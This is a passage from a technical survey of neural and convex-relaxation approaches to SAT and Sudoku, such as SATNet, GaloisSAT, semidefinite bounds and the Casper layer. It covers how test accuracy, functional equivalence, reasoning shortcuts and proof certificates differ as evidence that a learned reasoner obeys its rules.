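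OptGNN breaks this symmetry by starting from random vectors. Another remedy is to update a vector for each group of k points, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that for every k there is a satisfiable and a contradictory formula, with size proportional to k, that such a network can't tell apart. Their larger formulas encode whether every edge of a graph can be given a direction so that an even number of edges leave each point. Every edge leaves exactly one point, so this is possible only if the total number of edges is even. These networks therefore fail on parity problems, as the sum-of-squares hierarchy does, even though the networks don't solve a convex program.

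Random formulas rarely have this much symmetry. Peltonen and Wattenhofer required literals to take the same value if ordinary message passing can't distinguish them, then checked whether each formula still had a solution. Random 3-SAT formulas almost always passed this test after three rounds of message passing, but only 234 of 448 satisfiable formulas from solver competitions passed, however many rounds were used. Passing shows that the network could represent a solution, but it might not learn to find one.

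### Sampling true and false

Kim, Portner and colleagues (2026), in *GaloisSAT*, avoid soft clause values altogether. Their solver scores a clause whose literals have values s₁ to sᵤ as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sᵤ)

This is the product "or", but the solver applies it only to zeros and ones. Each variable has two adjustable scores, one for true and one for false. The solver adds random noise to both scores, picks the value with the higher score, and counts the satisfied clauses. This choice has no useful gradient, so the solver substitutes the gradient of a smooth version. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) had earlier used the same substitution to train networks on known rules, rounding each output at 0.5.

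With sampling, the solver scores only true-or-false assignments. This is a stronger reason to sample than Kim and colleagues' objection to soft values, which is that two variables at 0.5 satisfy "x or y" to degree 0.75. They consider this an overestimate, but 0.75 is the correct probability if the variables are independent coin flips.

Sampling loses an accurate gradient. Suppose x and y must differ, and both are currently false. The clause (x or y) is violated and pushes both variables towards true equally strongly, while (not x or not y) is satisfied and pushes neither. If both variables flip, the second clause is violated instead. The solver depends on its random noise to make them differ.

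GaloisSAT starts afresh on each formula rather than learning from examples. It then passes its preferred values for the variables to exact solvers, and its reliability comes from their search. To prove a formula contradictory, it takes the d variables whose values are least certain, tries all 2ᵈ combinations, and has an exact solver check each case. To find a solution, it fixes the variables whose values are most certain, which can rule out every solution if those values are wrong.

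On the 2024 SAT Competition problems, GaloisSAT was 8.41 times faster than the best existing solver on satisfiable formulas and 1.29 times faster on contradictory ones. These figures compare average running times, counting each problem not solved within 5,000 seconds as 10,000 seconds. Kim and colleagues sorted the formulas into satisfiable and contradictory beforehand. A user who doesn't know which type a new formula is would have to run both searches at once and divide the processors between them.

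### The same two formulas under each method

The other methods also give different results on Peltonen and Wattenhofer's two formulas. The contradictory one is the triangle from the start with x₃ negated, so at most five of its six clauses can hold.

| Method | Satisfiable formula | Contradictory formula |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz, best total | 6 | 6 |
| Product, best total | 6 | 5 |
| Separate hull for each rule | accepts both solutions and their blends | accepts only x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1/2 |
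| One hull for all rules | accepts both solutions and their blends | empty |
| Message passing, identical starts | same output | same output |
| Message passing that solves the SDP | 6 | 5.25 |
| GaloisSAT, best sample | 6 | 5 |

The semidefinite optimum of 5.25 is more useful than the product version's best total of 5, even though 5 is lower, because it proves that the six clauses can't all hold. The full hull also proves this, by checking all eight combinations of alternatives. Reaching 5 with a gradient method or sampling doesn't show whether 6 is possible. If every variable starts at 1/2, the product version's gradient is zero for both formulas, so training can't start.

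### Continuity, convexity and size

Continuity alone causes some losses. Suppose a rule requires exactly one of x and y to be true. If a layer's output changes continuously with its input, the output can't get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without passing through values that break the rule. This applies to the product and Łukasiewicz versions, and to SATNet's probabilities before rounding. DisjunctiveNet and GaloisSAT avoid invalid values by letting the output jump, but the true gradient is then zero or undefined, so both train with the gradient of a smoother problem.

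A convex relaxation must accept the halfway point between any two solutions. This is why a convex "or" fully accepts two variables at 0.5, and why ties can produce invalid answers. But convexity doesn't have to cause an integrality gap, because a linear score over the full convex hull always has a maximum at an actual solution.

The gap appears because the full convex hull is usually too large to write down, so practical relaxations check consistency only within small groups of variables. Nonconvex methods don't remove this difficulty. Graph networks that track groups of limited size miss the same kind of parity contradiction. The product version has no gap, but it gives no efficient way to find its maximum.

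SATNet's uneven scores for clauses with three or more literals come from its own encoding, not from any of these causes. The product and Łukasiewicz versions, convex hulls, GaloisSAT and the basic SDP all score such clauses correctly on every true assignment.

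## When passing tests and following rules come apart

Fuzzy logic and convex hulls start from written rules, but SATNet has to learn its rules. The usual evidence that it has learned them is a high score on new puzzles. However, "it learned the rules" can mean at least three things, and a high score supports only the weakest.

### Three meanings of learning the rules

The weakest is accuracy on a test distribution, the share of correct answers on inputs generated in some fixed way, such as Sudokus with 31 to 42 printed digits. It is an average, so it gives no information about inputs that the generating process rarely or never produces.

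Functional equivalence is a stronger requirement than passing tests, because the system must give the same answers as the rules on every admissible input, tested or not. Li and colleagues define two versions for learned formulas. Unique functional equivalence requires that whenever an input has exactly one correct completion, that completion is the formula's only best assignment. General functional equivalence also covers inputs with several correct completions, and requires every best assignment to be one of them. A Sudoku with a single printed digit has many solutions, so only the general version covers it.

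Li and colleagues checked the unique version for 4×4 Sudoku by going through every puzzle. The general version has too many partly filled grids for this, so they looked for a score above which every assignment satisfies the true rules and below which every assignment breaks them. If such a score exists, any correct completion of an input scores above it. The best assignment for that input then does too, so it also satisfies the rules. The decoded 4×4 rules passed this test once Li and colleagues added the rule that a cell can't hold two digits.

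A system may also store its rules as separate statements that a person or a program can read and reuse. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a network that stores Sudoku as a list of prohibitions. With only its prohibitions from ordinary Sudoku, the network solved none of 200 X-Sudoku puzzles, which also require each diagonal to contain all nine digits. Once it also had prohibitions learned separately on grids with only the diagonal rule, it solved all 200 at the first attempt.

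Neither test accuracy nor functional equivalence guarantees readability, and readability guarantees neither of them, as 4×4 Sudoku shows:

| System | Test accuracy | Equivalent to the rules? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules written into SATNet | 53.95% | no | yes |
| SATNet with learned weights | 99.89% | no | no |
| The learned weights, decoded, with an exact solver | 100% | yes, if the solution is unique | hardly |
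| A stored list of all the test puzzles and their answers | 100% | only on the list | no |

The second and third systems use rules from the same kind of training, but only the one with an exact solver is equivalent to Sudoku. A system therefore needs both rules equivalent to Sudoku's and a solver that finds what those rules imply.

### Two parity rules

A system can even store the right rules in readable form, pass every test and still fail. Take the rules

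a + b + c = 0 (mod 2)

a + b + c + d = 1 (mod 2)

Subtracting the first rule from the second gives d = 1, whatever the other values are. Suppose a system stores both rules exactly, solves them with the basic SDP and must report d. The input may supply any of a, b and c.

If the input is a = 0, the first rule requires b and c to be equal. That rule's probability distribution therefore gives b and c an average product of 1, and the second rule's distribution must give the same average. So b and c are equal there too and cancel, and only d = 1 satisfies the second rule. If a = 1, b and c must differ, and again d = 1. By symmetry, supplying b or c instead of a also gives d = 1.

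With no input, the SDP can satisfy both rules while d is false. Let the first rule's distribution give probability 1/4 to each of

000, 011, 101, 110

for a, b and c, and let the second rule's distribution give 1/4 to each of

1000, 0100, 0010, 1110

for a, b, c and d. Under both distributions, a, b and c are each true half the time, and each pair of them takes all four combinations equally often. The basic SDP compares nothing else, so it gives this solution a perfect score. It gives the same score to a solution with d true, and to any blend of the two. A relaxation that also kept track of the triple a, b, c would find the right answer.

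There are 23 ways to supply values for some, all or none of a, b and c without contradicting the first rule. The system answers 22 of them correctly and fails only when no values are supplied, so it would score 100 per cent on a test set that always supplies at least one. If a test generator supplied each value with a probability of 90 per cent, only one case in a thousand would reveal the problem.

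A system that has learned only "d = 1" gets all 23 right, but it cannot tell us c when a = 1 and b = 0. Whether it is functionally equivalent to the two rules depends on whether that question is admissible.

### What hides a failure of this kind

Tests miss such failures partly because their inputs fix many of the variables. SATNet's Sudoku boards have 36.2 printed digits on average, so about nine of the 20 cells that a blank cell must differ from are already filled in. On a board with 17 printed digits, the fewest that can determine a unique solution, about four are filled in.

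Tests may also be solvable by local deductions alone, which are enough for any bounded-width problem. Palm and colleagues introduced the recurrent relational network (RRN), a message-passing solver, in 2018. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that the RRN solved 98.9 per cent of boards from the collection it was trained on, but 79.6 per cent of a uniformly sampled collection. It solved 90.7 per cent of the boards in the uniform collection that can be solved with seven standard strategies. Those boards make up nearly two thirds of that collection, so the RRN must have solved only about 60 per cent of the rest.

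The number of printed digits is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. The RRN's boards have between 17 and 34 digits, yet they seem to be easier than random ones. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) sorts the same boards by the approximate length of their longest chain of deductions, each depending on the one before. One of its networks took more rounds of updating to solve boards with longer chains, with a correlation of 0.85. If the test set had contained only short chains, far fewer rounds would have looked sufficient.

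Finally, training may have fitted the weights to the kind of case in the test. The network in *The Lagrangian Brain* learned its prohibitions by counting, and found all 7,290 pairs of placements that Sudoku forbids. It also found three pairs that Sudoku allows but that were missing from its data by chance, and marked them as provisional. If it had kept them as rules, they would have excluded the true solution of 4.0 per cent of 1,000 test puzzles, so a solver with three false rules could still have scored 96 per cent.

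Researchers can also fit a system to a test. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) trained networks on easier Sudokus and tested them on harder ones. It chose the learning rate by accuracy on the harder ones, so the test puzzles influenced the networks being tested.

### Sudoku with fewer printed digits

SATNet solves 98.3 per cent of boards with 31 to 42 printed digits, but only 3.2 per cent of boards with 17 to 34. *Position* credits the second figure to Miyato and colleagues, who list it, but it had already appeared in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024). Du, Mao and Tenenbaum used SATNet's boards for training and the ordinary test, and the RRN's boards for the harder test.

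The same table in Du and colleagues gives the RRN the same two scores, 99.8 and 28.6 per cent, on typed boards as on handwritten ones, which looks like a copying error. This doesn't show that SATNet's entry is wrong, but other papers rely heavily on that single measurement, so it is worth repeating.

Du and colleagues' own system, IRED, learns a score called an energy, which should be lowest for the correct board, and uses gradient descent to search for boards with low energy. It solved 62.1 per cent of the harder boards. AKOrN, the network introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato and colleagues, 2024), solved 89.5 per cent. Its units are fixed-length vectors that rotate under one another's influence. For each board, AKOrN ran 128 update steps from each of 4,096 random starts and returned the answer with the lowest energy.

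The best result on this split is 98.5 per cent of the boards solved, by a neural cellular automaton, a grid of small identical networks that each take input only from neighbouring cells. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, ran it 2,048 times on each board and kept the answer with the highest average confidence.

| Solver | Attempts per board | 31–42 printed digits | 17–34 printed digits |
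|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 1 | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| RRN | 1 | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED | 1 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN | 1 | – | 51.7% |
| AKOrN | 4,096 | 100% | 89.5% |
| Cellular automaton | 1 | – | 66.1% |
| Cellular automaton | 2,048 | – | 98.5% |

*Position* argued for symbolic checks on the answers of purely neural solvers, and put their failure rate under such a shift at more than 10 per cent. The automaton reduces that rate to 1.5 per cent.

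Scores on ordinary boards hardly predict scores on harder ones. The RRN beats IRED on ordinary boards but solves fewer than half as many of the harder ones as IRED does. Du and colleagues also tested IRED with some components removed. The four versions scored between 97.0 and 99.4 per cent on ordinary boards and between 35.0 and 62.1 per cent on harder ones.

Other recent systems do well on hard Sudokus after training on hard ones, which is a different achievement. Sudoku-Extreme contains 422,786 test puzzles, including the hardest known. *The Lagrangian Brain* lists three networks trained on 1,000 puzzles of this kind, two of which scored 55.0 and 87.4 per cent in 2025 and the third 98.75 per cent in 2026. The better network in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* was trained on 180,000 of the RRN's boards. It solved 85.7 per cent of new boards in one attempt, and 99.3 per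 cent when it combined 1,024 views of each board.

A trained network can still fail on every board of a new size, even though the rules differ only in the number of digits. The main model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) learned from 9×9 boards and solved no 16×16 or 25×25 board, although it correctly filled in 52 per cent of the blank cells on the 16×16 boards and 31 per cent on the 25×25 boards.

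### Three explanations for the drop

SATNet's weights may contain errors that don't affect its answers on Sudoku boards with many printed digits. If the layer has never learned that two particular cells must differ, a third cell will often rule out the wrong digit anyway. This happens less often when fewer digits are printed.

The relaxation may also be too loose. Even if the weights are correct, fixing fewer vectors may give the others more room to reach a good score without representing any grid, as in the parity example with no input. Or the weights and the relaxation may both be adequate, but the layer may stop updating too soon or round the result badly. All three explanations predict that accuracy falls when the puzzle has fewer printed digits.

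*Position* attributes the drop to neural approximation, because the rules of Sudoku stay fixed while the number of printed digits changes. This excludes a change in the rules as the cause, but "neural approximation" covers all three explanations, which require different repairs. The two sets of boards also come from different collections, so they may differ in more than the number of digits.

Older work on linear programming shows how much a relaxation can do when the rules don't have to be learned. *Equivalence of L0 and L1 Minimizations in Sudoku Problem* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) writes Sudoku as 324 equations. The digit weights in each cell add up to 1, as do the weights for each digit across every row, column and box. The relaxation allows any weight between 0 and 1. The program minimises the total weight, but every grid that satisfies the equations has a total of 81, so this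 can't favour one grid over another. The program is therefore sure to find the solution only if no other grid of weights satisfies the equations and fits the printed digits.

They tested it on 49,151 puzzles with 17 printed digits, and it solved 41,722, or about 85 per cent. On the others it returned blends, with many weights at one half. Filling in one more cell correctly sometimes made the relaxation exact, as supplying a, b or c did in the parity example.

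A loose relaxation therefore needn't lose nearly as much as SATNet does, at least when the rules are right. But this depends on how the rules are written. If we write Sudoku as clauses instead of equations, the linear relaxation accepts a value of one half for every variable that the forced values leave open. SATNet's learned weights might produce an equally loose relaxation, so the comparison doesn't rule out the relaxation as a cause of SATNet's losses.

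A better solving procedure can recover many of the failures without changing the rules. Tang, Wu and Zhu (2015), in *A Warm Restart Strategy for Solving Sudoku by Sparse Optimization Methods*, started with the same linear program and its 85 per cent success rate. When an answer contained clashes, they deleted the clashing digits and solved the board again. If that failed, they tried single digits from the answer as extra clues. This raised the success rate to 99 per cent.

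AKOrN's results support the same conclusion. With its weights fixed, more update steps raised its score on the harder boards from 17 to 52 per cent, and choosing among many attempts raised it to 89.5. Most of its failures with the fewest steps must therefore have come from the solving process. Extra steps don't always help, though. Miyato and colleagues found that in a comparable network with ordinary attention layers, they raised the score on the harder boards from 14 to 34 per cent but lowered it on the ordinary ones from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

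Some of IRED's errors come from the learned energy itself. Du and colleagues found invalid boards with lower energy than the correct one, so even a perfect search would have returned the wrong answer. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) reports no such ranking errors for another solver on 2,048 Sudokus. The solver's selection method picked the correct answer whenever the network had produced one, so the 24 remaining errors were all on boards for which the network had produced no correct candidate.

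The cause varies between systems, so we can't infer SATNet's from theirs. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that on the ordinary boards SATNet got wrong, the correct grid always scored better than SATNet's answer. This suggests that the relaxation or the solving caused the errors, but only on boards with many printed digits. No published test appears to have compared these scores on harder boards, which have fewer.

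### An experiment that would separate them

Such a test could use an ordinary trained SATNet with its weights fixed. It would start from boards with about 36 printed digits and remove a few digits at a time, stopping before any board had more than one solution. The finished grids would stay the same, so a drop in accuracy could not come from differences between puzzle collections.

For each board that SATNet got wrong, three checks would follow.

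1. Give the learned weights and the printed digits to an exact solver. If it finds a wrong grid that scores at least as well as the correct one, with the best auxiliary values for each, the weights are wrong for this board.
2. If the correct grid is strictly best, apply the eigenvalue check to SATNet's vectors. If they fail, let the updates run for longer and from new random starts until they pass. If the answer is then correct, the layer had stopped too soon.
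3. If the vectors are optimal and the answer is still wrong, the relaxation is loose. Either the vectors score better than the correct grid, which is an integrality gap, or they tie with it, as in the parity example. Rounding with many random planes and scoring each result would show whether the correct grid can still be recovered from them.

The exact solver may be the bottleneck, since Li and colleagues could not verify the full 9×9 formula because of its size. A single board is easier to check because its printed digits fix hundreds of variables. Any search method that finds a wrong grid scoring better than the correct one is enough to show that the weights are wrong.

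A second version of the layer, used as a control, would have fixed weights. These would be the correct pairwise weights described earlier, which reward placed digits and penalise clashes. If its accuracy also collapsed as digits disappeared, we wouldn't need wrong weights to explain SATNet's drop. If its accuracy stayed high, the most likely cause would be the learned weights, either because they are wrong or because they make the relaxation looser than necessary.

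### Digits that the network never learned to read

SATNet can also fail before any reasoning starts. In visual Sudoku, where a convolutional network first reads the handwritten digits, SATNet's score of 63.2 per cent depended on leaked digit labels. Chang and colleagues traced the leak to the error measure used in training.

SATNet returns values for all 729 variables, including those it received as input, and the training error measured how far all of them were from the finished board. In ordinary Sudoku, the input values are already correct, so they add no error. In visual Sudoku, they are the convolutional network's readings, so including them in the error trains that network directly on the correct digits. When Chang and colleagues left the input cells out of the error, accuracy on ordinary Sudoku stayed at 97.6 per cent, but accuracy on visual Sudoku was 0 per cent in all ten runs, and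 the convolutional network read digits no better than chance.

This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols with what they stand for. Replacing SATNet with an exact solver wouldn't remove it, because the solver would still receive meaningless digits.

Topan, Rolnick and Si describe a repair in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*. They first sorted the handwritten digits into nine groups by appearance, without labels. The rules of Sudoku can't determine which group is which digit, because any of the 362,880 ways to match nine groups with nine digits turns a valid grid into another valid grid. The labels on the blank cells can, so they trained SATNet with an error measure that rewards a one-to-one match between groups and labels. They then fixed the match and continued with ordinary training.

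The result was 64.8 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the version with leaked labels. The repair requires groups at least about 88 per cent accurate, and four of ten attempts at sorting fell short. It also requires knowing in advance how many kinds of symbol there are.

Even a few reading errors can sharply reduce accuracy. When Topan and colleagues changed one printed digit on each typed board, SATNet's accuracy fell from 96.6 per cent to 3.2 per cent if the altered board still had a solution, and to 0 if it had none. (The 3.2 per cent matches SATNet's score on the harder boards only by coincidence.) A low score on handwritten boards can therefore come from errors in reading or in reasoning. Etcheverry and colleagues report that their automaton solved 87.8 per cent of easy handwritten boards and 18.9 per cent of hard ones. To explain that drop, we would also need to know how often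 it misread a digit.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network can also learn the wrong symbols and still give the right answers, which is harder to notice than a score of 0 per cent. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network is given the correct rule, but it has to learn what "pedestrian" and "red light" look like from examples of stopping and going. It may learn to report a red light whenever it sees either one, and the car will still stop every time it should.

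The error becomes dangerous when another rule uses the same symbols. Suppose that in an emergency the car may go through a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the car drives on. The original task would not have revealed the error, because every decision in it was correct. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also concludes, from a similar example, that a correct answer doesn't establish that a system interpreted its symbols as intended.

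When the rules are explicit, we can sometimes work out in advance whether they leave room for a shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem whose variables are the network's outputs and whose values are their possible meanings. Take four outputs, n₀ to n₃, that should mean 0 to 3, and suppose the training task requires only that

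n₀ + n₃ = 3

n₁ + n₂ = 3

If each output must have a different meaning, eight readings satisfy both equations, but only one is correct. Fixing the meaning of n₁ as 1 also determines the meaning of n₂, but the meanings of n₀ and n₃ could still be swapped.

An obvious check for shortcuts is whether swapping two meanings ever turns one valid reading into another. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a swap does this, there is a shortcut, but that a shortcut can exist even if no swap does. For example, suppose three outputs must satisfy n₁ = n₀ + 1 and n₂ = n₁ + 1, modulo 3. No swap preserves both equations, but adding 1 to every meaning does, so there are three valid readings. Deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so finding a shortcut is as hard as SAT. Labelling some of the symbols can remove shortcuts. In favourable cases the number of labels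 needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of valid readings, but in the worst case every ambiguous symbol needs one.

SATNet falls outside this analysis because it has no written rules. When a network learns symbols and rules together, an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the network reads every digit d as 9 − d. If it has also learned to subtract the sum of its two readings from 18, every answer is correct. If we replace the learned rule with ordinary addition, the answer is wrong unless the digits add up to 9.

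## What would justify trusting a relaxed reasoner's answer

How much assurance we need depends on what we plan to rely on. A network that misreads every digit and makes up for it with a wrong rule still adds correctly. That may satisfy someone who only wants sums, but not someone who wants to reuse its digit reader. The table lists five kinds of assurance, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assurance | What it establishes | What it needs | What it leaves open |
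|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | a low average error rate | many fresh cases of the right kind | any single answer, and other kinds of input |
| Checking an answer | this answer obeys the rules | written rules | claims that no solution exists |
| Certificate from a relaxation | this formula has no solution | written rules and a tight enough relaxation | everything, if the relaxation finds no contradiction |
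| Rules built into the layer | every answer obeys the rules | written rules that are simple enough to compile | whether a valid answer is the best one |
| Proof of functional equivalence | the learned rules are right for every input | the true rules and a manageable problem | whether the solver applies the learned rules correctly |

### How many tests are enough

A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of answering n independent test cases without a mistake. If it makes none, setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, of about 3/n. Bounding the error rate at 1 per cent therefore takes 299 error-free tests, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. Defresne and colleagues tested their learned costs, with an exact solver, on 1,000 Sudokus with 17 printed digits and got every one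 right, which gives a bound of 0.3 per cent for such puzzles. SATNet made 17 errors on 1,000 boards, which gives a bound of about 2.5 per cent.

These bounds hold only for new cases from the same distribution as the tests. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common as in the tests, the error rate grows at most w-fold, so a bound of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent when w is 10. There is no bound for kinds of input that never occurred in the tests. SATNet's original test had no boards with fewer than 31 printed digits, so its drop in accuracy from 98.3 to 3.2 per cent on harder boards doesn't contradict the original result.

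Even within one distribution, an average can hide large differences. A network in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) solved 90.9 per cent of a sample of hard Sudokus. It solved every puzzle with 45 to 52 blank cells, but only 59.5 per cent of those with 60. Success at one board size doesn't imply success at another. The model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* trained on 9×9 boards solved 95 per cent of 4×4 boards but none larger than 9×9.

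*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measured error rate for a Sudoku network. The network keeps a list of possible digits for each cell and repeatedly deletes some. If a round of deletions produces neither a solution nor a conflict, the network guesses the digit of one undecided cell and continues. In training, wrongly deleting a digit is penalized eight times as heavily as wrongly keeping one. In 1.27 million evaluations, the network gave 4 wrong answers and otherwise answered correctly or gave no answer. If the evaluations were independent, this bounds the rate of wrong answers at about seven per million. The bound applies only to puzzles from the benchmark the network was trained on, and Davis and colleagues stress that they measured the network's reliability but did not prove it.

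### Checking one answer

For a SAT formula, checking an answer means finding a true literal in every clause, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. For Sudoku, it means comparing the grid with the printed digits and looking for repeats in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. If the puzzle has only one solution, a grid that passes is that solution.

A separate program that compared each answer with the rules and the printed digits would have caught all four wrong answers from Davis and colleagues' network. Each puzzle has a single solution, so any other grid must break a rule or change a printed digit. Their system has no such program, and the network itself determines whether a grid is finished and free of conflicts.

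Checking an assignment can't confirm that no solution exists. For MAXSAT, it shows how many clauses the assignment satisfies, but not whether another assignment satisfies more. Showing that a problem has no solution, or that an assignment is optimal, requires a proof that covers all assignments, which a relaxation can sometimes provide.

### Proofs that work in one direction

A relaxation keeps every true solution, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Sinjorgo and Sotirov give an example in which the proof is short enough to check by hand. The formula has four clauses:

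(not x₁), (x₁ or not x₂), (x₂ or x₃), (not x₃)

Let yᵢ be +1 when xᵢ is true and −1 when it is false. The number of broken clauses is then

F = (6 + y₁ + y₃ − y₁y₂ + y₂y₃)/4

Sinjorgo and Sotirov write F − 1 as a sum of two squares, though one is enough:

F − 1 = ((2 + y₁ + y₃ − y₁y₂ + y₂y₃)/4)²

A square is never negative, so every assignment breaks at least one clause. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying it out and replacing each yᵢ² with 1, without trusting the program that found it.

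Real solvers return decimals that satisfy such an identity only approximately, but we can allow for the error. The solver's proof has the form F − λ = zᵀMz, where λ is the claimed lower bound, z lists N products of labels, and M should have no negative eigenvalue. Suppose the coefficients on the two sides differ by δ in total, and the lowest eigenvalue of M is −e. Each product in z is +1 or −1, so their squares add up to N, and F is at least λ − δ − eN. If this corrected bound is above zero, the formula is unsatisfiable. With 2,400 products, a size that Sinjorgo and Sotirov's method handles in under four minutes, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ lowers the bound by 0.0024.

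If the relaxed problem does have a solution, we usually learn nothing about whether the formula is satisfiable, as with the GAP relaxation when every clause has at least three literals. But in some larger relaxations of 3-SAT, a solution of rank at most two guarantees that a satisfying assignment exists. This holds for Anjos's R₂, and Sinjorgo and Sotirov proved it for a relaxation with a different set of products.

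SATNet's program can't even prove that a board has no solution. It only requires the vectors to have length 1, so it is always feasible, and the layer fills in a contradictory board as readily as a valid one. We could still get a proof if we knew a score that every correct grid reaches under the learned weights. A board whose relaxed optimum fell short of that score would have no solution. Li and colleagues established such a score for 4×4 Sudoku when they verified the decoded rules.

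### Layers that can only give valid answers

If the rules are known, we can build them into the network so that no output breaks them. *Casper*, from November 2026, describes a layer that does this for variables with finitely many values. It takes a network's probabilities and sets the variables in a fixed order. For each variable, it picks the most probable value that the rules still allow given the earlier choices. It then adjusts the probabilities just enough to make that value the most probable overall.

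In a procedure like this, earlier choices could leave no allowed value for a later variable. To prevent this, Casper compiles the rules beforehand, starting with the last variable. If some rules for a variable would together leave it without a value, the compiler adds a rule on earlier variables that keeps those rules from all applying at once. With the compiled rules, every output satisfies every constraint.

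A valid answer can still be a poor one. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the network classifies pictures of coloured shapes, and the rule is that yellow shapes are always circles. Suppose the network gives yellow a probability of 0.4, red 0.35 and blue 0.25, and gives square 0.9 and circle 0.1. If Casper sets the colour first, it picks yellow and must then answer "yellow circle", which has a probability of 0.04 if we multiply the network's two estimates. If it set the shape first, it would answer "red square", which is also valid and has a probability of 0.315.

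Casper's results on pathfinding show the same difference between a valid answer and the best one. The task is to find the lowest-weight path across a map from the game Warcraft II, given only a picture of it.

| | Valid paths, 12×12 | Cheapest paths, 12×12 | Valid paths, 30×30 | Cheapest paths, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Network with Casper | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

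On the smaller maps, adding the layer only after training worked almost as well as training with it, and 78.3 per cent of the paths had the minimum total weight. Most of the gain therefore comes from enforcing the rules on the final answer rather than from training with them.

Compiling the rules can take a long time. With n variables of up to k values each and r rules, the paper's bound on the time is a multiple of (r + n)kʷ⁺¹. The width w is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable is tied to, counting ties that the compiler adds. In Sudoku, whichever cell comes last shares a row, column or box with 20 earlier ones, so w is at least 20 and kʷ⁺¹ is at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰.

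*Casper* tested Sudoku with handwritten digits, enforcing the rule against repeats separately in each row, column and box, which doesn't guarantee a valid board. A neural solver with the layer completed 66.0 per cent of boards correctly, compared with 25.2 per cent for the best competing method. The score rose to 84.7 per cent when another network blanked out doubtful cells and an exact solver refilled them.

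### Proving that learned rules are right

Casper needs written rules, but SATNet is meant to learn them. Li and colleagues' two versions of functional equivalence both require every best assignment of the learned formula to be a correct completion. The unique version covers only inputs with exactly one correct completion, while the general version also covers inputs with several.

Unique equivalence and general equivalence differ even for a puzzle with two cells that must hold different digits. If the only digits are 1 and 2, filling one cell determines the other, so a learned formula must rank different digits above equal ones to satisfy unique equivalence. With three digits, filling one cell leaves two choices for the other, so no input with a blank cell has exactly one correct completion. Unique equivalence then places no constraint on the formula, so even a formula that ranks equal digits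 above different ones satisfies it, though that formula fails general equivalence.

The two definitions coincide if inputs may set any subset of the true-or-false variables, instead of only whole cells. Suppose a wrong assignment were the best one for some input that has a correct completion. We could add values from the wrong assignment to the input until adding any more would rule out every correct completion. Any remaining correct completion would then disagree with the wrong assignment on every open variable. Since each variable has only two values, there is exactly one such completion. By unique equivalence it scores better than the wrong assignment, so the wrong assignment was not the best. Setting individual variables allows inputs such as "this cell is not a 3", so there are many more inputs to check.

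To verify unique equivalence for 4×4 Sudoku, Li and colleagues only had to check the 85,632 puzzles with no unnecessary printed digits, because adding a correct digit to a puzzle rules out some wrong grids but never the solution, so the solution remains the best. 9×9 boards have about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, which is too many to enumerate, and exact solvers couldn't settle the question for the decoded 9×9 formula either.

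A proof based on the form of the weights would not depend on the size of the board. For example, the pairwise weights described earlier give one point for each digit placed and subtract two for each clash, including two digits in one cell. Removing a clashing digit loses one point and gains at least two, so the best assignments have no clashes. On a 9×9 board, a clash-free assignment scores at most 81, and only a completed grid reaches that score. These weights are therefore generally equivalent to Sudoku, and the same argument works for larger boards. Trained weights may not have this form, but the version of SATNet that learns only 18 numbers for pairs of variables is small enough for someone to check whether its weights do.

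Even a proof of equivalence covers only the rules, so to be sure of an answer we also need to use an exact solver or check the result.

### The case for symbolic checking

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kong, Zhang and Liu argue that neural constraint solvers should rely on symbolic methods when three conditions hold: the problem has hard constraints that someone can write down, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. They propose that every answer should pass a symbolic check before it reaches the user. If an answer fails, the network gets some chances to correct it, and then an exact solver takes over.

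Part of their evidence is that neural solvers do badly on harder Sudokus. SATNet's score collapses, and AKOrN still fails on 10.5 per cent of boards after 4,096 attempts at each. They contrast this with NeurASP, a 2020 system in which a neural network reads the digits and a logic-programming solver applies written rules. NeurASP was trained on only 25 examples, whereas the RRN needed 216,000, and its answers always satisfied the constraints for the digits it had read.

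NeurASP had less to learn because its designers gave it the rules. Kong, Zhang and Liu accept this, and their point is that anyone who can write the rules down shouldn't make a network learn them. That is a good reason to use written rules where they exist, but it doesn't show that networks learn rules inefficiently when nobody has written them down.

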